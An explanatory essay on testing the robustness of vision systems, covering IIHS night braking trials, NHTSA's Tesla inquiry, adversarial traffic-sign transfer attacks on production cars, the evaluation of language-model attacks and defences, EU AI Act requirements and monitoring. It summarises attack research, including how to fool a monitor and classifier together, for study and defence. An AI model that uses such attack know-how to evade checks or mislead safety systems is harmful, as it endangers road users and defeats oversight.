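Pedestrian automatic emergency braking detects a person in the car's path and brakes if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, rates these systems by driving cars towards dummies on a track. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the child and adult dummies in its standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Before 2024, the institute gave separate ratings for day and night.

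The night rating matters because nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). Past IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey's study for the institute, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, examined whether brighter clothing and better street lighting, which help drivers see pedestrians, also help the braking systems.

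### A change of clothing and lighting

Kidd and Spivey tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. In the earlier night ratings, the Forester had earned "superior", the highest grade, and the CR-V had earned "advanced". The CX-5 had no night rating. All three systems use cameras, and two also use radar.

Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black trousers with a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux; the US highway agency recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams in all 24 combinations of direction, outfit and lighting. Two other conditions used high beams, with the dummy in black and no street lighting. The researchers planned up to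 three runs per condition but stopped early if a car clearly failed to respond or almost fully stopped twice in a row.

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Forester in one of 53 (2%). These rates combine all outfits and lighting levels. The published results don't break them down by outfit, but they do give the average reduction in speed before impact. A reduction of 100% means the car never hit the dummy, and 0% here means it hit the dummy every time without slowing.

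| Car, low beams | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
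| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V and the CX-5 hit the dummy in every run when it wore reflective strips. The CR-V also hit it in every run with the reflective jacket, so the nine runs in which it avoided the dummy were all with black or white clothing. The clearest evidence against the strips comes from the CX-5. Under 20 lux, it slowed by an average of 84% for the dummy in black clothing, but did not slow at all when strips were added to that clothing.

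On the unlit road, the reflective jacket helped the CX-5, which slowed by 53% for the jacket and 30% for plain black. The CR-V didn't slow for any outfit there, so its results don't show whether clothing made a difference. With the dummy in black, high beams raised the average speed reduction from 0% to 40% for the CR-V and from 30% to 68% for the CX-5.

Which of these two cars did better depends on the measure. The CX-5 had slightly more collisions, but it cut its speed by 41% on average, compared with 22% for the CR-V. An impact at 5 mph counts the same in a collision total as one at 25 mph, although it does much less harm.

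Each figure in the table averages at most six runs, three in each direction, so one run can shift it by 17 points or more. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing under brighter lighting may therefore be due to chance, and Kidd and Spivey see no evidence that more lighting makes the systems worse. The averages also combine the two directions, so a value of 50% could mean that a car stopped every time the dummy came from one side and never when it came from the other.

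The CR-V's "advanced" rating and its 84% collision rate can't be compared directly either, because the study used different outfits and lighting from the rating test. With low beams and no street lighting, the CR-V didn't slow even when the dummy wore black, the outfit closest to the standard one. The effect of clothing is easier to judge from runs within the study that differ only in the outfit.

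### Why strips that help drivers may hinder a braking system

Drivers recognise a walking person by the way the limbs move, even when they can see little else. Reflective strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints shine in the headlights and make this movement visible from a distance. Experiments with human drivers support this effect, which researchers call biological motion perception. A braking system may rely more on the outline of the body than on the movement of the joints, in which case the same strips could hide that outline.

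Kidd and Spivey say the cause is unclear, but suggest that the systems may have treated the bright strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of a whole human figure. They measured the car's speed, not its detector's output, so they couldn't tell whether the network missed the dummy, mistook it for something else, or detected it but the braking software treated the evidence as too weak to act on. Their suggestion also doesn't obviously explain the results for the jacket, to which the CX-5 responded but the CR-V never did. The Forester's results show that a 2023 car could handle these outfits, but the study did not establish what the Forester did differently.

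A second conjecture is that manufacturers design their systems too narrowly around the test dummies. Safety organisations use dummies built to common specifications, which Kidd and Spivey warn may encourage this. ImageNet-C's public list of corruptions raises the same concern. Kidd and Spivey did not examine how any manufacturer developed its braking system, but they recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing, which would reduce the benefit of designing so narrowly.

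Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow material, which might keep the outline of the body visible. Kidd and Spivey left that outfit to later research. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has since tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. In those tests, cars avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019. But night-time results with the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

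### The inquiry into Tesla's software in poor visibility

Glare, fog and dust can degrade everything the camera sees, whereas clothing changes only the pedestrian's appearance. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software handles such conditions. Despite its name, the software only assists the driver, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced a function that is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. If it works, the driver may be able to take over and avoid a crash.

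NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.4 million cars in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. A new document with the same title (NHTSA, 2026) defines the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect that the cameras' performance has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately.

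The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. In the crashes it has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

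Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. As of March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has said publicly that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare.

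Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million cars would require knowing how often the software operated in glare or fog, including the times when it warned the driver early enough and no crash followed. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked for much of what a task-specific test would measure. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it first appears, and then to warn the driver. NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car itself can't clear, so ordinary rain or darkness may fall outside the definition if wipers or headlights can deal with it.

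Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one of them to 23 September. The regulator has to complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). An October 2026 timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists the March upgrade as the latest step in this inquiry, so the defect remains an allegation.

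### Altered signs in the laboratory and on the road

An attacker could alter a traffic sign so that a car's camera system misses or misreads it. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated such an attack with physical stop signs. The attack succeeded 63.5% of the time against the network they designed it for and 18.9% of the time against other networks. Press reports warned that altered signs could confuse self-driving cars, but the experiments used research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs.

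Results from one car are weak evidence about cars in general, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. To keep the cars anonymous, they published a list of five models that includes the four they tested. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs, and one recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

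Wang and colleagues tried three attacks meant to hide a sign, published in 2018, 2019 and 2022. Because manufacturers keep their networks secret, the researchers designed the altered signs against public networks and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars. This is called a transfer attack. They used two public networks for each attack and tested five functions, which made 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

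The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. Each run started beyond the distance at which the car normally detected the sign, about 50 metres. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. The speed limit criterion was later because all three cars with this function displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

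| Attack | Network it was designed for | Other laboratory networks | Commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| 2019 | 60.5% | 46.1% | 10.0% |
| 2022 | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Average | 74.3% | 51.6% | 6.7% |

The first two columns give the success rates in the original papers. None of those papers had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. In the laboratory, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on the networks they were designed for, so the low results on the cars are unlikely to be due to the copies being weak in general.

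The average of 6.7% comes entirely from two of the 30 combinations, in which the attack succeeded in all three runs. The attack failed in every run of the other 28. Both successful combinations were against stop-sign recognition in the car that recognises both kinds of sign. The same car displayed the speed limit correctly under every attack. A buyer who knew only the average would underestimate the risk to this car's stop-sign recognition, on which two of the six attacks worked every time.

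Laboratory results were also a poor predictor of which attacks would work on the cars. The 2022 attack carried over to other laboratory networks almost 90% of the time, and its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it had no effect on these four cars. The 2018 attack carried over less than 20% of the time, yet it was one of the two that fully succeeded on a car. Wang and colleagues could not explain why that car's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that newer network designs take years to reach production cars.

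Three runs per combination leave considerable uncertainty. If the runs are treated as random draws, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely work on these cars in these conditions. They are weaker evidence about white-box attacks, which Wang and colleagues did not try on the cars.

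Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested only four of those brands and one model from each.

### How remembering a sign changes the result

The gap between laboratory networks and cars may exist partly because cars store the signs they detect. To test this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. The usual method of tracking objects between video frames keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, so these cars must store the sign another way, apparently until they pass its position.

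For a car with this memory, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance $d$, drives at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to detect and store it. The approach then contains about $m=d/(vt)$ periods in which it could do so. If the attack succeeds in period $j$ with probability $f_j$, and the periods are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden is

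$$P_{\text{hidden}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j .$$

For an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough:

$$P_{\text{false sign}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

If the attacker has a 50% chance of success in each of five periods, they hide a real sign about 3% of the time but produce a false one about 97% of the time. A test of the network alone, which averages over video frames, would give 50% for both.

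Wang and colleagues tested the three hiding attacks on laboratory networks, with printed stop signs up to 30 metres away. They then used this reasoning to estimate the attacks' effect on a car with memory, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Attack | Known network: average over frames | Known network: with memory | Six other networks: average over frames | Six other networks: with memory |
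|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Memory lowers the estimated success rate of the 2018 attack on the network it was designed for from 56.8% to 6.6%. The attack hid the sign in almost every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The network misses the sign in many frames as the car approaches, but a car with memory would usually still register it.

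On the six other networks, the average estimate with memory is 12.6%, much closer to the 6.7% on real cars than the 51.6% in the original papers. But memory can't fully explain the low rate on real cars, because one of the four cars showed no memory of signs and every attack on it also failed. The scoring may have had a similar effect on that car, if a brief appearance of the stop sign on the display was enough to count as recognition. The car with the vulnerable stop-sign function had memory, so the two successful attacks must have kept the sign hidden throughout the approach.

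Assuming that the periods are independent probably makes hiding a sign seem harder than it is. A network that fails to detect an altered sign at one moment may well fail again at the next, because the sign and the light are the same. If an attack has an 80% chance of success in each of five periods, its chance of succeeding in all five is 33% if the periods are independent, but 80% if it always succeeds in all of them or none. The all-or-nothing results on the cars suggest that the periods are strongly dependent.

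The low test speed also made the attacks less likely to succeed. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. If the attacker has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each one-second period, the formula gives a 5% chance of a successful attack at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. Attacks that failed on the parking roof could therefore succeed more often at normal speeds.

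This calculation counts a sign as recognised even if the car detects it at the last moment, which may be too late to help. At 30 mph a car covers the last 10 metres in three-quarters of a second, and a driver who relied on the display could not stop in that time. The 2018 attack could therefore still cause a system failure even if the car eventually detects the stop sign. Detecting a speed limit late does no such harm, because the new limit applies only from the sign onwards. The tests did not address whether a driver would also miss the stop sign.

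The drawback of memory is that the car also keeps false detections. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with the 2019 attack, a false stop sign would succeed 87.6% of the time against a known network and 64.2% against other networks. Hiding a real sign would succeed 45.1% and 12.4% of the time, respectively. They did not try false signs on the four cars. A designer could require several consistent detections before the car stores a sign, which would make false signs harder to produce but real ones easier to hide.

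## What test results justify saying about a deployed system

In the traffic-sign tests, one attack hid a stop sign from a laboratory network in more than half of the video frames, but the researchers estimated that it would rarely fool a car that stores the signs it has detected. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a network and the second a whole car. Most short claims about robustness leave out such differences.

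### What a claim has to state

"Robust to lighting changes" is too vague to test. If the network misses a person at dusk, its developer can reply that the claim never covered dusk. Carlini and colleagues describe the same problem in research on attacks: without a stated threat model, either no experiment can contradict a claim or almost any experiment can. A claim that others can check includes these details:

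| What to state | Example for a classifier on a taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|
| Perturbation family and range | One brightness shift for the whole image, up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| How the tester chose the changes | At random, with all shifts equally likely |
| Search effort | None, or 500 steps from each of ten starting points |
| Attacker's knowledge | No attacker, or one who knows the network and its defences |
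| Images | 1,000 daytime images, none of them from the training set |
| Error counted | Any wrong label, or only a person labelled "no object" |
| Object of the test | Version 2.3 of the network, or the whole system with camera and alerts |

The stated range also determines what would refute the claim. Suppose a developer claims robustness to changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.5, and an attacker finds a harmful change larger than that. Carlini and colleagues consider this discovery useful because it may show that the system has little practical value, but it does not refute the original claim.

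Robustness tests can follow a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, under which testers assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Developers may keep a small amount of information secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and if attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random noise that the system draws afresh for every image meets both conditions. A fixed list of numbers that the system always adds to its output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

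The number of search steps means little unless the search had stopped finding new failures. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the steps finds no more failures, and plotting the attack's success against the size of the allowed change. If accuracy stays high when the attacker may alter an image beyond recognition, the attack is faulty. They also recommend reporting accuracy on unchanged images, since a defence that lowers it may do more harm than good where attacks are rare. Meeting every item on their checklist doesn't prove that a defence works, and some of the strongest defences don't meet all of them.

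### "Robust to lighting changes", rewritten

Suppose a developer has tested an invented runway classifier in three ways. The vague claim could then become three precise ones:

- **Random sampling.** "We drew 3,000 images at random from daytime operation and gave each a random brightness shift of up to 0.1. Version 2.3 of the network labelled all of them correctly. With 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than 0.1% of images drawn and altered in this way."
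- **Search.** "On 1,000 other daytime images that the network labels correctly, a search with full knowledge of the network placed a shadow that darkens part of the image by up to 0.3. It found a wrong label for 140 images, so worst-case accuracy on these images is at most 86%."
- **Proof.** "For 985 of the same 1,000 images, a verifier proved that the label stays correct under every uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1. It found counterexamples for nine and ran out of time on six, so worst-case accuracy is between 98.5% and 99.1%."

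The sampling result and the nine counterexamples are compatible. If each of those nine images fails under only 5% of the brightness shifts, the average failure rate is 0.045%, and 3,000 draws have about a one-in-four chance of finding no failure.

The rewritten version also shows that shadows are the main weakness, which the phrase "lighting changes" had obscured. Elboher and colleagues proved results like the third claim for the Airbus prototype, but their brightness proofs did not cover shadows. None of the three claims covers night, glare or the alert the pilot receives, each of which would need its own test.

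### What 3,000 draws without a failure establish

After $k$ independent draws without a failure, the 95% confidence limit on the average failure rate $p$ is roughly $3/k$, so 3,000 draws give a limit of about 0.1%. With one failure in those 3,000 draws, the limit would be about 0.16%, and with two, about 0.21%.

An error rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a limit of 0.1% allows an average of 108 wrong frames an hour. The software that combines the frames may correct isolated errors, but long runs of errors are harder to correct.

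The calculation also requires the draws to be independent. Suppose a tester takes 100 photographs and makes 30 randomly lit copies of each, for 3,000 tests. If the network fails on 1% of all photographs however they are lit, the chance that the tester picked none of those is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. With 3,000 separate photographs, it would be practically zero. From 100 photographs without a failure, the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of photographs fail in this way. Consecutive frames from one video cause the same problem because they show nearly the same scene.

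Random draws provide no information about conditions that the tester left out. If a share $u$ of real use consists of such conditions, the network might fail in all of them, so the only justified limit on the overall failure rate is

$$(1-u)\,p+u .$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $u$ is 2%, the limit is 2.1%. Making the test a thousand times as large under the original conditions would lower the limit only to 2.0%. Adding the missing conditions would help far more.

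The worst case also remains open, because a harmful lighting setting may be too rare for random draws to hit.

### Realistic attackers or worst cases

Researchers disagree about which tests deserve the most effort. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that security researchers should study realistic attackers and give more weight to ordinary errors. Seven months later, Carlini and colleagues called for evaluators to search for the worst case with attacks adapted to the system. Ian Goodfellow, who helped start this field, co-wrote both papers.

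Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system whose attacker would have to obey those rules. A vandal who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning. Wind also blows signs down, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

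Real attackers face other limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film it from a television screen, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the image from scratch. A thief can show anything to the face scanner on a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that was then the best defended against small pixel changes. They altered only the background and left the digits legible, but they did not limit the size of the changes. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the image at a random angle. It took a median of six tries to cause an error.

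In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary images until the system gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this attack easier. The standard ResNet-50 in the pixel-change experiments misclassified 23.9% of unchanged photographs, so an attacker would need about 4.2 tries on average. The adversarially trained version misclassified 45.5%, which reduces the average to 2.2 tries.

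Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit on pixel changes is highly restrictive and that few people would profit from making self-driving cars misread signs. But they think a worst-case search is useful even without an attacker because it can reveal failures too rare for random testing to find. A precise limit on the changes also lets researchers compare defences by the same measure.

What a test result justifies saying depends partly on how far robustness to small pixel changes carries over to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues believed that the best defences did not generalise. The later ImageNet-UA results suggest that a little of the protection carries over, but not enough to justify calling a network robust.

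The disagreement also depends on whether anyone can measure the worst case reliably. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that passed their developers' tests and later failed. They therefore consider accuracy on kinds of change left out of training a more reliable, though limited, measure. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that nobody can automate such attacks. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about published worst-case figures, but it also supports Carlini and colleagues, because only adaptive attacks exposed the failures.

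Goodfellow added a separate view to the 2018 paper. He argued that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect attacks. Suppose attackers have altered a share $q$ of the images. A defence costs $a$ points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains $b$ points on attacked ones. If an error on an attacked image does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, the defence is worthwhile when

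$$q>\frac{a}{a+kb}.$$

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 21.6 points and raised its accuracy under the strongest attack at $\epsilon=4/255$ by 33.8 points. If errors on ordinary and attacked images do equal harm, the training reduces total harm only when attackers have altered more than 39% of the images. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.6%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. That figure comes from a ten-step attack, so the threshold would rise if a better search lowered the defended network's accuracy.

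The choice of test therefore depends on who or what changes the images:

| Deployment | Source of the changes | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian braking | Clothing, darkness, weather | Track tests with varied clothing and light, and random samples from real driving |
| Aircraft taxiing aid | Light, weather, camera movement | Thorough search or proof over those changes, because rare failures can be costly |
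| Filter for banned images | People who want to get an image past it | Adaptive search over all changes that keep the content recognisable |
| Face unlock on a phone | A thief who can show it anything | Attempts with masks and replicas on the complete phone |

Gilmer and colleagues' approach fits pedestrian braking best, since ordinary clothing and darkness already cause collisions. For the taxiing aid, Carlini and colleagues' worst-case search is valuable even without an attacker, if it covers changes that can happen on an airfield. The filter needs both approaches because its attackers adapt to it but have no reason to keep their changes within an epsilon-ball.

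### Why evaluation is becoming harder

Image classifiers are comparatively easy to evaluate because they return one label from a fixed list. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr, who wrote much of the earlier guidance, are coauthors.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as an error, because a language model produces free text and judging whether an answer is harmful requires interpretation. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can also get a near-perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful answers as the defence.

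The perturbation family is also hard to define. It makes sense to limit how far an image may change, because an altered photograph of a cat should still count as a cat, but an attacker's text has no natural limit, because a language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the input. Gradient search is much less effective on text than on pixels because text consists of separate symbols. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do.

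Vision-language models share only some of these problems. Their image input is still pixel values, so an attacker can use gradients to search for harmful images. But the attacker can also change the written question, and the tester has to judge a free-text answer. A test that alters only the image and uses multiple-choice questions avoids both complications, but it covers a small part of how people use these models.

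Companies also update the models behind online services without announcing it, so another researcher may be unable to repeat a test on the same version. Any claim about such a service therefore needs to include the version number.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their pessimism. One is that the field has finally moved from artificial problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may generally be true, but see progress mainly in average-case results and hardly any in the worst case. They recommend that researchers state whether a paper is meant to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding. Work that exposes a real weakness can be valuable without a precise definition of harm, but work meant to advance understanding should study a narrow, formally defined problem.

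### What official texts require

The main binding text on robustness is the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must also declare the accuracy levels and the measures they used in the instructions for use.

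Article 15 sets separate requirements for accidents and attacks. For robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults that arise in the system or its surroundings, which would include fog on a lens. For cybersecurity, they must withstand people who try to exploit their weaknesses, with measures that include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake.

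A fixed suite of corruptions could therefore provide evidence about accidental changes, but very little about attacks, because an attacker can choose changes outside the suite. In effect, Article 15 requires more than a fixed suite wherever attacks are a relevant risk. But it sets no test or pass mark, and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A provider could test with an untuned ten-step attack or a thorough adaptive one, and could not tell from the article alone which is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

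Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The law presumes that a system meets the corresponding requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard for testing robustness.

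The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet either. A 2026 amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

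Article 15 does not directly apply to many of the vision systems in the earlier cases. Separate EU legislation covers cars and civil aircraft. The amendment also removed AI in products under the Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the high-risk rules (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). This may exclude many industrial robots.

The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also narrows the definition of "safety component", one of the terms that determine whether a system is high-risk. A system meets the definition only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that stops a lift door from closing on a person would probably qualify, but one that inspects products only for cosmetic faults would not.

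The international texts are more specific about testing, though they do not have the force of law by themselves. The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical methods goes beyond a fixed suite by tying the test to an intended domain of use and an acceptable failure rate. The 2023 ISO/IEC standard covers proofs, which a fixed suite cannot provide. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives developers standard terms for the attacker's knowledge but doesn't require anyone to run an attack. A developer who combined all three could state nearly every detail in the table of elements, but would still have to decide which perturbations matter for the task.

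### Monitoring and fallback

Conditions after release may differ from those in the tests, so a deployed system needs a way to detect unfamiliar images and respond safely. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. A car might slow down or hand control to the driver, and a taxiing aid might alert the pilot that it can't interpret the scene.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that a defender often cannot tell whether a system is under attack or has met something new but genuine. The immediate response can be the same, since a car with a blinded camera should slow down whether the cause is dust or sabotage. The cause matters afterwards, because dust calls for more test images from dusty roads, while sabotage calls for an adaptive test.

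False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose poor visibility affects 1% of 10,000 images, and a monitor detects 90% of the affected images but also raises an alarm for 2% of the clear ones. It gives 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. A driver who hears about two false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore them. Carlini and colleagues recommend that developers whose systems can refuse to answer show how each alarm threshold affects accuracy on ordinary images.

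An alarm that comes just before impact counts as a detection in this calculation, even though it leaves the driver no time to act. NHTSA has asked Tesla about such delays.

An attacker may try to fool the monitor and the classifier together, so a fair test has to attack both. Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order of moves matters. If attackers settle on a method first, the defender can train a detector on their images, but if the defender releases a detector first, attackers can design images that avoid it. A company that can update its filter quickly may do well enough by reacting to the attacks it sees, whereas a device that is rarely updated has to resist attacks that nobody has tried yet.

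Some protection comes from outside the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues note that the iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map and a heatmap of the face as well as a photograph. A social media site can ban an account after its first prohibited upload, so the attacker can't try many versions from the same account. It can also let users report images that its filter missed. An attack that needs thousands of attempts may therefore fail against the whole service even if it defeats the filter in a laboratory.

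### Retesting after updates

A test result applies to the version the developer tested. Retraining changes a network's weights, so proofs for the old network do not carry over to the new one. A new camera changes the images, even if the network stays the same, so the developer needs new samples from that camera. Changing only an alarm's threshold leaves proofs about the network valid, but the developer has to repeat the tests of the whole system.

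Old attack images are useful for a quick check after an update. If the new version fails on them, it has a known weakness, but passing is little evidence that it will withstand new attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that an adaptive attack has to account for any changes developers make to a defence after an evaluation. It compares the final adaptive attack to a last evaluation on test data, so this attack should differ from those the developer used while adjusting the defence.

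Random sampling has a similar problem when a developer tests many candidate versions. Suppose ten versions each have a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 draws without a failure. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

A developer who releases the version that passed and claims 95% confidence ignores the other nine attempts. Testing the chosen version on 3,000 fresh draws would restore the claim's original meaning, provided the developer reports the result either way.

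Updates can also change a system's legal position in the EU. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new rules apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the AI Act, providers are also expected to plan how they will monitor their systems after sale, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these plans no longer have to follow a Commission template, so providers can choose what to record. For a vision system, a useful record would include the software version, the conditions in which the monitor raised an alarm and the errors that users reported. Developers can use these details to identify conditions missing from the original test and add them to the next one.
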